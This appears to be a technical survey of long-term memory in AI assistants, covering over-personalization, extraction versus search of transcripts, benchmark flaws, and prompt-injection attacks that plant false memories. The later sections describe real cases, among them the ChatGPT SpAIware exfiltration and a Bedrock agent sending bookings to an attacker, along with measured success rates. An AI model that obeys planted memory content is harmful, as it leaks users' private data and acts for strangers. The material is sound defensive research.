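|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The first two columns overstate how often memory does harm in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. They gave each model only one attempt at the helpful cases. The comparison between models is more useful. Claude Opus 4.5 made nearly full use of helpful memories and seldom brought up unrelated ones, so a model can do both well. Across all 18 models, the two abilities were only weakly related.

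These scores show that models can use a relevant memory, but there is less evidence on how much users gain from it. Human judges preferred answers from prospection-guided retrieval to those from other memory systems, but the comparison didn't include an assistant without memory. When Wang and colleagues had people rate answers for usefulness, larger changes in the model's behavior didn't bring proportional changes in the ratings. The value of personalization also depends on the task. A model that adapts its tone to the user's mood might be welcome in a conversation about grief and irritating in one about tax.

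### How much the controls recover

A developer can filter memories before the model reads them, or tell the model to use them more carefully. Most of the tested methods reduced misuse, but many also made the assistant worse at using memories that would have helped:

| Control | Effect on misuse | Effect on useful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Load only entries with a similarity of at least 0.6 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Unrelated memories: 50% → 0%. Deferring to beliefs: 88% → 14% | Failures: 20% → 97% |
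| Have a second model choose the entries (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Unrelated memories: 50% → 31%. Deferring to beliefs: almost no change | Failures: 19% → 27% |
| Remind the model to check relevance, show it examples, or condense the memories with several agents (Hu and colleagues) | Scores up by as much as 20% | Recall down by as much as 8.5% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate (Xiang and colleagues) | With the full history, accuracy on conflicts between memory and evidence up 31.6 points | Accuracy on personalized requests down 13–21 points |
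| Ask the model, "Are you sure?" (Xiang and colleagues) | Average accuracy down 9.9–27.7 points | Accuracy on personalized requests down 22–46.3 points |

At 0.6, the similarity threshold practically turns memory off, although it looks like the strongest control. It would almost certainly exclude the nut allergy when the user asks for a party menu, since useful facts can have a similarity to the request of 0.3 or less. Having a model choose the entries preserves much more of the benefit of memory but does little to reduce agreement with the user, possibly because a user's belief about a subject looks relevant to a question about it.

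Asking the model to think first about whether it needs the memories works well against irrelevant details. Wang and colleagues found that, with both a profile and retrieved conversations, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for leaving out such details from 21.5 to 81.0, recovering about three-quarters of the points lost to memory. The score for covering useful options rose only from 22.1 to 36.3 (29% of the loss), and the score for resisting agreement rose from 0.4 to 21.0 (38%). It is easier for a model to delete a mention of the user's job from an answer than to notice an option it never considered.

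Better instructions can improve the balance between avoiding misuse of memories and keeping helpful personalization. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method that rewrote the prompt after studying examples of a model's failures. The resulting prompt instructs the model to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones, and never to treat the user's opinions as fact. On average across five models, it struck a better balance than a prompt that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the grading rules. An instruction to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed helpful personalization.

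Users can do little about narrowing by changing how they ask. Tan and colleagues found that asking for diverse answers had almost no effect, and that it helped little to raise the temperature above the usual 1.0, which makes a model's word choices more random. Rewording the question ten ways produced more variety, but every memory system's answers were still less varied than those of the same model without memory. Retrieving 20 entries instead of one recovered only a small part of the lost variety.

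Another option is to limit memories by topic. OpenAI added project-only memory to ChatGPT in August 2025, and Claude keeps a separate memory for each project. None of these experiments tested such limits, but the limits should prevent many of the failures in which a memory from one part of the user's life turns up in another. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between test cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the problem depends heavily on which memories the model sees. But topic limits can't stop a model from agreeing with a belief the user expressed in the same project. They would also prevent a model planning a party from seeing an allergy the user mentioned in a hiking project.

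A chat without memory removes all the effects of stored memories. Grush recommends one for casual experiments, which also keeps the experiments from becoming memories. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini scored 83.1 overall without memory and between 40.5 and 56.0 with it, and no filter or instruction closed that gap. The model may still be too agreeable without memory, since the five models that Jain and colleagues tested sided with someone in the wrong 30–73% of the time even with no context. Users also have to decide before they start that they won't need anything in memory, and anyone who plans a party this way has to remember Priya's allergy themselves.

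## Testing whether extracted memory beats the full record

Most of the results so far compare one memory system with another. A developer also needs to know whether any of these systems beats the simplest alternative, which is to keep every transcript and let the model read or search them.

### What extraction loses and what it saves

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, call an extractor's choice of what to keep "a bet placed before the question is known". If the developer then deletes the transcripts, any detail the extractor left out can't be recovered. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) raises this objection to storing only extracted facts.

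Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, give three examples of questions that a model answered correctly from the transcript but wrongly from extracted facts:

| Question | What memory contained | Answer from memory | Answer from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many days passed between my visits to two museums? | An interest in art-themed day trips, without dates | 0 | 7 |
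| What was my previous occupation? | The user managed interns at a startup | Managed interns at a startup | Marketing specialist at a startup |
| How often do I attend yoga classes? | Twice a week | Twice a week | Three times a week |

The user had changed the yoga schedule in a later conversation, and the change never reached memory.

In return, the model reads about 2,900 tokens of extracted facts per user instead of 101,600 tokens of conversation, a 35-fold reduction. This makes replies cheaper and usually faster.

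### Reading the whole record

In a March 2026 study, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured both sides of this trade-off. Their memory system used the Mem0 library, with GPT-5 nano extracting facts and GPT-5 mini answering from the 20 closest matches. They compared it with two models that read the full history, GPT-5 mini and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and PersonaMem v2, which tests whether answers stay consistent with a user's habits and preferences.

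| Benchmark | Average history | Extracted facts | Full history, GPT-5 mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 tokens | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 23,000 tokens | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| LongMemEval | 101,600 tokens | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |

With GPT-5 mini, reading the full record beat the memory system by more than 33 points on two of the benchmarks. The gap was only 7 points on PersonaMem v2, probably because a lasting preference fits into a short entry more easily than a sequence of events does. GPT-OSS-120B did no better than the memory system when it read the same LongMemEval histories, so the full record helps only if the model can use a long context.

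The study tested only one memory system, which used a small extractor, and a stronger extractor might have lost less. GPT-5 mini judged the answers, including its own.

The memory system cost more than reading the full history at first, but less for each later question. Extracting the facts from one LongMemEval history cost $0.0435, and each answer then cost $0.0013. Reading the full history cost $0.0265 for the first question but only about $0.0036 for each later one, because of *prompt caching*. The provider keeps its processed version of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. At the time of the study, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged 10% of the normal price for the reused tokens.

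| Questions asked | Extracted facts, total cost | Full history, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

The lines cross at about 10 questions. They cross at 13 for a history of 30,000 tokens and at 9 for one of 500,000.

### Working out the break-even point

A developer can make a similar estimate for another product, counting every cost in ordinary input tokens of the answering model. Suppose that the history has $H$ tokens and that extraction costs $e$ per history token. A turn with extracted memory requires the model to read $M$ tokens of memory. A turn with the full record requires it to reread the history at a fraction $c$ of the normal price. Extraction then saves $cH - M$ per turn and pays for itself after

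$n = \dfrac{eH}{cH - M}$

For a history of 600,000 tokens, with $e = 1.5$, $c = 0.1$ and $M = 2{,}000$, this gives

$n = \dfrac{900{,}000}{60{,}000 - 2{,}000} \approx 15.5$

so extraction pays off at the 16th turn. Without caching, $c = 1$ and it pays off at the second.

An extraction cost of 1.5 is realistic. The prices that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit report imply about 1.7, even though their extractor was the smaller of the two GPT-5 models. For every token of conversation, its prompts totaled 2.4 tokens and its output 0.8 tokens.

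When the memory is small compared with the history, $n$ is close to $e/c$, so the length of the history hardly affects it. But if $cH$ is no larger than $M$, extraction never breaks even. With the numbers above, this is true of any history of up to 20,000 tokens.

The formula assumes that the history is already in the cache at the first turn. If the first reading costs the full price, as in the March study, the break-even point becomes

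$n = \dfrac{(e - 1 + c)H}{cH - M} \approx 6.2$

which means the seventh turn. Caches also expire. If the cache lapses between conversations and each conversation has five turns, extraction pays off with the first message of the second conversation. Working against extraction, the formula leaves out the cost of consolidating old entries and of extracting again from each new conversation.

The formula's main weakness is that it ignores accuracy. On LongMemEval, the memory system became cheaper per question after about 10 questions, but it gave many more wrong answers. Measured by cost per expected correct answer, it becomes cheaper only after about 37 questions. This measure still treats a wrong answer as merely useless, although one may cost the user far more than a fraction of a cent.

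### Searching the record instead

The formula also compares extraction only with rereading the full record. Searching the transcripts needs no extraction and adds only a few passages to each request, so extraction loses most of its cost advantage when compared with search.

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems, including Mem0, with embedding search over the original messages. Qwen3-30B both built the memories and answered the questions. The benchmarks were LongMemEval and a version of BEAM with histories of about 100,000 tokens.

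| Method | LongMemEval | BEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the full transcript | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Best of the six memory systems | 64.0% | 53.9% |
| Searching all messages, embedding model from 2021 | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Searching all messages, embedding model from 2025 | 78.0% | 56.0% |

With the older embedding model, the best memory system scored slightly higher than this search on LongMemEval. Changing the embedding model put the search 14 points ahead. Comparing a memory system with an outdated search can therefore make extraction look more useful than it is.

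The gap shrank when every method used the newer embedding model and could give the answering model at most 1,000 tokens. Search scored 73.2% on LongMemEval and the best memory system scored 69.0%. On BEAM, the scores were 57.7% and 54.4%. Search also did better on questions about facts that had changed and questions that combined several conversations, which memory systems should handle well. The memory systems did better on questions the history couldn't answer, by 7 points on LongMemEval and 15 on BEAM, but these benchmarks contain only 30 and 40 such questions, and a different memory system came first on each. Memory also helped a very small answering model, and most larger ones when they could read only 200 tokens.

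These savings can take a long time to offset the tokens used for extraction. LightMem, the best of the six on LongMemEval, used about 114,000 tokens to build a memory, then about 1,100 fewer tokens per question than search. If all tokens were priced equally, it would break even after about 100 questions, but its accuracy was 14 points lower than search's.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different search method. Their software uses embeddings to retrieve 128 passages of up to 256 tokens each, then a second model compares each passage with the question and keeps the best 15. It came first among the memory systems in six of seven settings, although its lead on LongMemEval was only 0.13 points. It indexed a conversation of nearly a million tokens in 20 minutes, while the other memory systems that finished took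 between 3 and 27 hours. When the researchers replaced the original passages with extracted facts, the score on one group of tests fell from 48.3% to 28.7%. Much of this drop came from tasks in which the history contains worked examples for the model to imitate, so the drop probably overstates the loss for personal facts.

*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) tested five methods on 491 questions from three datasets, including 200 from LoCoMo. The best method, called an "external key-value store", searches embeddings of the original turns rather than extracted facts. On LoCoMo, it found 57.3% of the relevant evidence in its top five results. A window of recent messages, the same window with web search, periodic summaries and a graph of people and things each found 0.5% or less.

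This is weak evidence against background extraction, because Cherif's benchmark doesn't include a store of facts written by a language model or a model that reads the full transcript. A small 7-billion-parameter model generated all the answers, and their word-level F1 ranged only from 0.127 to 0.156. The reported average of 5,126 retrieved tokens per question is also hard to explain. Cherif attributes it to LoCoMo's long turns, but also gives their average length as 19.6 tokens, so five turns would total about 100 tokens.

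Search does very poorly when one change affects other facts, as in the STALE scenario where a broken leg rules out cycling to work. Bao and colleagues included such questions from the MEME benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 48.2% of them correctly when it read the full history, 3.7% with search, and 9.2% with the best memory system. It reached 82.3% when the researchers gave it exactly the right evidence, so the main difficulty seems to be finding all the evidence.

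A model can compensate for some of this by searching repeatedly. Li and colleagues let a model try different keywords, narrow the dates and read the messages around each match, for up to four rounds. GPT-5 mini scored 89.3% this way on a subset of LongMemEval's longer histories, which have about 1.5 million tokens, too many for a million-token window.

These results come mostly from direct questions about the past, such as "How long is my commute to work?", which already contain good search terms. A request for a birthday menu doesn't mention a guest's allergy, and background extraction is mainly meant to supply such facts unasked. LongMemEval has only 30 questions that test whether a model applies a preference unprompted. Zhou and colleagues found that search did better on those questions, 80.0% to 76.7%, a difference of one question.

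Developers can also keep both the extracted facts and the original messages. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing the messages with extracted facts lowered overall accuracy, although it helped with questions that required combining information from several conversations. Adding the facts to the search index while still giving the model the original messages raised accuracy by 5.4% on average. The facts made the right passage easier to find, and the passage still contained the details.

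### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure

LoCoMo consists of ten long two-person conversations, each with up to about 30 sessions. Of its 1,986 questions, 1,540 ask about single facts, facts spread over several sessions, dates or general knowledge. The other 446 have no answer in the conversation. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), the scoring gives a correct refusal on these questions the same mark as an invented answer. Many comparisons, including that of Bao and colleagues, use only the 1,540 answerable questions.

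The remaining answer key has errors too. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 wrong answers, or 6.4%. The listed answer to one question is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a photo caption mentions a red sports car. A separate check in *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 errors in 314 questions, almost the same rate. The audit also tested a commonly used AI judge with deliberately wrong answers. The judge rejected about 89% of answers with wrong names or dates, but accepted 63% of vague answers that had the right topic but none of the details. A memory system could therefore still score well if it finds the right conversation but loses the details.

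LoCoMo's answer key is wrong on 6.4% of questions, so a perfect system should score about 93.6%. Bao and colleagues' search scored 93.7% with GPT-4.1 mini. Lenient judging may explain why it exceeded that limit. Either way, LoCoMo has little room left to distinguish good systems.

LongMemEval resembles real use of an assistant more closely. Human experts filtered and rewrote its 500 questions. A language model then placed the facts needed to answer them in conversations about other things, such as a mention of a new car in a question about car insurance. The questions test five abilities: finding a detail, combining information from several conversations, reasoning about time, tracking facts that change, and recognizing that the answer is unknown. To test the last ability, 30 questions contain a false assumption. For example, one is about the number of fish in a 30-gallon tank that the user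 never mentioned.

Most published scores are for LongMemEval-S, whose histories are about 115,000 tokens each. Current models can read a whole history at once, so penfieldlabs calls the benchmark a test of the context window instead of memory. The researchers also surrounded the evidence with unrelated chats, chosen to avoid conflicts. A real user's history would contain many similar conversations about the same job and family, which are easier to confuse.

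### Where the scores stand

The best results on LongMemEval-S are now close to the maximum. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports 479 and 475 correct answers out of 500 in two runs with Claude Opus. The software, from Chanhnourack's own memory product, searches the original sessions instead of extracting memories in advance. In another comparison, the full system got 474 right and a simpler search got 454, so a strong model with ordinary search already reaches about 91%.

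Differences of a few answers at this level mean little. When Chanhnourack had the same judge score the 479-point run again, three verdicts changed and the total fell to 478. That equals the score published for a system called Chronos. Even with a perfect judge, a score $p$ on $N$ questions has a margin of error of about

$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$

For a score of 95% on 500 questions, this is 1.9 percentage points, or nearly 10 answers.

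Published percentages also aren't always comparable. Chanhnourack recounted Mastra's 94.87% as 468 correct answers, or 93.6%, because Mastra had averaged the scores for each type of question without weighting them by the number of questions. Chanhnourack recounted OMEGA's 95.4% as 466 correct answers, or 93.2%. A project that reported 481 correct answers had used a version of the benchmark with only the sessions that contained the evidence, about two per question instead of 40 to 60.

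The choice of answering model can make a larger difference than the memory method. Given the same retrieved text, the models that Chanhnourack tested got between 93 and 479 answers right, although some also had different tools and settings. Results for the same method on LongMemEval vary widely between studies:

| Study | Answering model | Full transcript | Mem0 | Search of the original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
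| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.6% | Not tested | 67.0% (on histories of about 1.5 million tokens) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 22.2% | 57.0% | 78.0% |
| Bao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 65.6% | 66.4% | 87.5% |
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5 mini | 82.4% | 49.0% | Not tested |

Mem0 reports that its 2026 version scored 94.4%, compared with 92.8% for ByteRover and 71.2% for Zep, but warns that the three results come from different answering models, judges and search settings. Scores also depend on the prompt. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) found that telling a model the question type inflates its scores, especially on questions about time and questions designed to provoke invented answers.

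### Finding the stage that failed

Zhou and colleagues also tested extraction separately from search. They traced the evidence for each BEAM question to the memory entries made from it, then gave those entries directly to the answering model. With entries from four of the six systems, the model still did much worse than with the original messages, which suggests that those systems' extractors had lost information needed for the answers. With the right entries from the other two, MemoryBank and A-Mem, it did nearly as well as with the original messages, but it scored 21 to 22 points lower when the systems had to find the entries themselves. MemoryBank stores the original exchanges beside its summaries, which probably explains why it lost so little. Scores fell by a similar amount when ordinary search had to find the right messages, so better search would help with or without extraction.

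Tao and colleagues tested the stages on a larger scale in DyadMem, their October 2026 benchmark of 61,210 questions. Given the correct memory entries, the 20 models answered 78.7% to 96.3% of the questions correctly. When they had to build, update and search their own memories, the average fell to 47.7% for the open-weight models and 57.4% for the proprietary ones. The models were especially poor at updating. On average, 84% of the deletions by open-weight models and 78% of those by proprietary models were wrong.

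The final score also depended on how readily a model guessed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best extractor but answered only 42.4% of the questions correctly, partly because it refused to answer 42.1% of them. Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen3.5-9B by 43.6% to 38.1%, although it was worse at extracting, updating and retrieving memories. It refused less often, and 27.4% of the answers that earned credit had no support in the memories it had retrieved, compared with 10.3% for the larger model. Every question in DyadMem has an answer, so a model can gain points by guessing but never by refusing. The main results don't include a model that reads the full transcripts, so they don't show whether extraction was worth doing.

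### A test plan for a builder

A developer can avoid many of these problems by running several versions of the same assistant on the same conversations and questions:

| Version to compare with extracted memory | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| No memory | Whether memory improves answers at all, and which ones it makes worse |
| Full transcript, where it fits | What the model loses by not reading everything |
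| Plain search over transcripts, with a current embedding model | Whether extraction adds enough to justify its cost |
| Correct memory entries, chosen by hand | How many errors remain when extraction and search both work |

All the versions should use the same answering model and judge, and all except the full transcript should have the same limit on how many tokens they can load. The developer should record the cost and delay of both building the memory and answering each question. The test should add conversations one at a time and ask questions in between, to show how the memory store behaves as it grows. Most benchmarks don't measure this because they load the whole history first.

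Each stage also needs its own score. Developers can score extraction as HaluMem does, by the share of important facts stored and the share of stored entries that are true. For updating, they can count missed changes and wrongful deletions. For search, they should measure how often all the necessary evidence reaches the model, since the best models in DyadMem ranked a relevant entry first for 85–89% of questions but found less than 63% of the evidence they needed. At the answering stage, an answer should get credit only if the loaded text supports it.

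The questions should resemble what users will ask. Direct questions about the past are easy to write, but the set also needs ordinary requests that depend on a fact the request doesn't mention, questions about changes the user only implied, and requests where the model should ignore memory, as in the over-personalization tests. Some questions should have "not known" as the right answer. LongMemEval has only 30 such questions, which is too few to compare systems, because a score of 75% on them has a margin of error of about 15 points. With 200 questions, the margin is 6 points. Next to this score, the developer should report how often the system refuses answerable questions, to show whether it refuses too often.

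Counting the questions on which two versions disagree is more informative than comparing their total scores. In Chanhnourack's comparison, the full system correctly answered 23 questions that the simpler search got wrong, and missed 3 that the simpler search got right. A developer who tests a change only on past failures can also miss the harm it does elsewhere. When Chanhnourack added a step in which a model checked each answer, it corrected 3 wrong answers, but in a test on 58 correct answers it made 11 of them wrong.

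People should check some of the AI judge's verdicts without knowing which system wrote each answer. In *EvalMem* (2026), three trained reviewers practiced on 30 examples, then judged 120 randomly chosen answers without seeing the system's name or the AI judge's verdict. The answers people check should include vague ones on the right topic, because the judge in the LoCoMo audit wrongly accepted answers like these.

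Finally, the developer should have people check a random sample of real memory entries, with the users' permission. For each entry, a reviewer can open the source message and check whether the message supports the entry, whether the entry is about the right person, and whether it still seems true. If 200 entries contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Reviewers should also read some complete transcripts and list any important facts the extractor missed.

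## Keeping planted content out of memory

Checking entries against their source messages catches many of the extractor's mistakes, but it can miss a *planted memory*, an entry that a third party caused the assistant to store. The entry may match the transcript word for word, because the assistant read that text on a web page or in an email. The mistake is treating the text as something the user said or wanted.

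Attackers can plant memories through *prompt injection*, in which text from an outside source gets a model to follow a stranger's instructions. If the assistant has no memory, the effect ends with the conversation, and the attacker has to get the text in front of the model again next time. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that one successful write to memory is enough to affect later conversations.

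### How an outside claim becomes a fact about the user

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a blog post that praises an accounting program. An extractor might later store "User prefers this accounting program", although the user never gave an opinion. In the next conversation, the entry looks just like one the user dictated, and nothing shows the user or the answering model that it came from the blog post.

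*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) tested how often this happens, using 350 pairs of agent transcripts. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one transcript and, in the other, from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a tool's output. The researchers combined seven extraction prompts, most adapted from real products, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the extractor turned at least some outside claims into apparent user facts, decisions or standing rules, and in the remaining one it stored no outside claims. On average, extractors stored 26% of the outside claims, and about two-thirds of the stored ones gained authority that their source didn't have.

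Extractors also make tentative remarks sound certain. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), every extractor removed the hedging from at least four of five test sentences.

Automatic loading gives a planted entry more chances to do harm. Dash and colleagues compared two agent systems running the same model. Hermes writes to memory freely and loads it at the start of every session, while OpenClaw writes less and retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. Hermes stored the planted content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. The overall attack success rate was about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw, calculated by multiplying each attack type's storage rate by the share of stored entries that affected a later session. The two systems differ in other ways, but the features that make background extraction convenient also seem to make planting easier.

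### Three documented cases

The best-known early case involved ChatGPT's saved memories. Within three months of their rollout, Johann Rehberger found that emails, blog posts and documents could cause ChatGPT to store false ones, according to Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*. In one demonstration, ChatGPT stored as fact that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. In a more serious later demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a planted memory made the macOS app send an outsider everything the user typed and every reply, in that conversation and in later ones. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, but Futurism reported that the fix only closed the route by which the data left. Outside content could still plant memories. OpenAI has since redesigned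 ChatGPT's memory, so the case is weak evidence about the current product, but it does show that memories can be planted without background extraction.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the problem in a background process in 2025. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that summarizes each session when it ends and loads the summary into later sessions. After the assistant read a malicious web page, its reply looked normal, but the summary contained the page's hidden instructions. Several days later, the assistant booked a trip as requested and silently sent the booking details to an outside server. Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional filters off, and Amazon responded that turning them on provides effective protection. A single demonstration can't show how often such an attack would work, with or without the filters.

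Microsoft (2026) found ordinary companies trying something similar for marketing. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted attempts, and Microsoft says the prompts' effect varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors in its own Copilot.

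### Success rates against an attacker who adapts

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planting succeeds against a simulated email assistant. The attacker could only send the user an email. After reading it, the assistant went through 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned something sensitive, such as their income or health. An attack succeeded if the assistant then emailed those details to the attacker. For each defense, software revised the malicious email for up to 40 rounds, and the researchers tested the best version on new cases, with 60 attempts per result.

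Without a defense, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked the details in 80% of attempts when Mem0 extracted the memories, 85% with notes saved during the conversation, 85% with search over past conversations, and 100% when the model read the recent history directly. Keeping full transcripts therefore does not prevent leaks. GPT-5-mini leaked the details in 85% of attempts with Mem0, 15% with saved notes, 80% with search, and 60% with recent history. Its rate with saved notes may be lower because the prompt told the model to write a note when the user asked.

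The table shows what four defenses did for Gemini. "Tasks completed" is the average success rate over seven kinds of harmless task.

| Defense | Extraction with Mem0: attacks that succeeded | Extraction with Mem0: tasks completed | Search over past conversations: attacks that succeeded | Search over past conversations: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% | 85% | 99% |
| Store only the user's messages | 10% | 76% | 5% | 89% |
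| Stop writing once the session includes outside content | 5% | 66% | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 20% | 79% | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending in any session that involves outside content | 0% | 65% | 0% | 71% |

Gemini leaked details in 5% of attempts even with no memory, so small differences among the lowest attack rates mean little. Some defenses also make one kind of task impossible, which isn't visible in the averages for completed tasks.

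### Storing only what the user said

If the extractor reads only the user's messages, an attacker's email never reaches it. But users then can't ask later about something the assistant told them, such as a plan it proposed. When Das and colleagues tested this restriction with search over past conversations, Gemini's success on tasks that depend on such information fell from 95% to 25%, and GPT-5-mini's from 100% to 0%. With Mem0, however, Gemini's success on two kinds of email task unexpectedly rose by 42 points, which they attribute to less clutter in memory.

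This defense fails when the user's message contains someone else's words. The buttons that Microsoft found put a company's text into the user's message, and people often paste articles and emails into a chat. Software would have to mark text from links and pasted documents as outside content before extraction.

A stricter rule stops all writing to memory once the assistant has read anything from outside. This loses facts that have nothing to do with the outside text. If the assistant reads an email and the user then mentions that they have moved to Leeds, the assistant doesn't store the move. *AgentKernel* (2026) similarly objects to labeling a whole session as untrusted, because a single web excerpt can make most of the session's memories unusable. Labeling each entry separately keeps more memories usable, but an attacker may be able to obscure which source an entry came from.

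### Recording where each entry came from

Better extraction instructions are an easy first step. When Zhan and colleagues required extractors to keep a particular claim, 55.8% of the outside claims gained unwarranted authority. This fell to 9.9% when the instructions also said to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed it, and no more of the user's own statements were lost. In another test, the software automatically determined the source of each entry and stored it as a separate label. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

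Showing a model a label doesn't guarantee that it will follow the label. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) simulated an office assistant over 60 sessions and compared showing labels to the model with enforcing them in software. The software blocked any payment or message that relied on an outside memory until the user confirmed it. Each model was tested on 150 planted items. The last three columns show how many requests the model completed correctly without involving the user, in runs without an attacker.

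| Model | Attacks succeeded: no defense | Attacks succeeded: labels shown | Attacks succeeded: labels enforced | Completed alone: no defense | Completed alone: labels shown | Completed alone: labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
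| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Four models almost always refused to act on memories labeled as untrusted, but GPT-6.1 Terra and Llama 4 Maverick often acted on them. A developer who might change models therefore can't rely on labels alone.

For the four models that respected the labels, showing labels without enforcing them reduced useful work more than enforcing them did, because consolidation merged trusted entries with untrusted ones. When a model asked the user to confirm a supplier's bank account, for example, the software later merged the answer with the untrusted entry on the same subject. The merged entry took the untrusted label and eventually expired, so the model asked again. Of Gemini's 155 requests for confirmation, 80 concerned something the user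 had already supplied. The enforced version avoided this by never merging the two kinds of entry.

### Refusing instructions and holding entries for review

A developer can also screen entries before storing them and reject those that contain instructions. Screening works best against attacks with recognizable commands or triggers. The best of four filters that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of these, but only 43% of attacks that looked like ordinary facts or records. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found that the same filter on another model caught 85% of direct commands but only 6% of politely worded ones.

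Torres and colleagues built a stricter screen, in which a model scores each candidate entry on seven points, including its source, its potential for harm and whether it gives an instruction. Without a defense, agents stored about 98% of the planted content. With the strictest version of the screen, three larger models let through 15% on average, but Llama 3.1 8B let through 77%. Adding a second check when the agent retrieved memories brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12% for the larger models and to 20% for Llama. The agents lost little accuracy on ordinary questions. The attackers didn't know about the screen, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the adaptive attacks in *Trojan Hippo Bench*.

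Screening each entry separately when it is written can also miss entries that become harmful only in combination with others or in a particular later situation, as Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison*.

Banning instructions from memory also excludes useful ones, such as an accountant's new address for invoices or a team's rule for naming files. Even without a ban, a cautious model can fail to save useful information. In Motwani's test, GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight legitimate payment accounts that arrived in outside documents, and 5% of its requests later lacked a detail they needed.

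Someone could instead review new entries before the assistant uses them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which people audit candidate memories before the system stores them permanently. No entry has to be lost, but the assistant can't use an entry until someone has read it, which removes much of the convenience of background extraction. Reviewers also make mistakes. In Motwani's simulation with Llama, the user saw about ten confirmation requests per 100 tasks. If the user approved half of the bad requests, 15% of attacks succeeded, compared with none if the user rejected them all. People would have fewer entries to read if they reviewed only those that came from outside and could affect a payment or a message.

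### Limiting what a memory may authorize

Instead of trying to keep every planted entry out, a developer can limit what an entry is able to cause. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose that a claim $q$ in memory should never have more authority than the least trusted source $o_i$ that supports it:

$\text{authority}(q) \le \min_i\ \text{authority}(o_i)$

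Their software compares this authority with the risk of the action. An agent can use an outside memory to look something up, but it needs a recorded confirmation from the user to make a purchase, send a message or change a password. Without the defense, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to unauthorized actions in 93% of the researchers' synthetic cases. The defense blocked all such actions in their tests, as long as the software had labeled sources and risks correctly. The legitimate high-risk actions in these tests already had the user's confirmation, so the results don't show how often users would have to confirm actions.

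In Motwani's test, 15 of 105 requests with a known correct answer depended for the first time on a legitimate fact from outside, such as a supplier's bank account. Each of these needed one exchange with the user, so every model completed the other 86% alone. After the exchange, the software treated the fact as the user's own, and using it again required no further exchanges. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many different outside facts an assistant relies on. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might not.

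Das and colleagues blocked all sending once outside content was involved. This needs no judgment from the user but is far more disruptive, because the assistant can no longer read an email and reply to it, which is much of what an email assistant is for.

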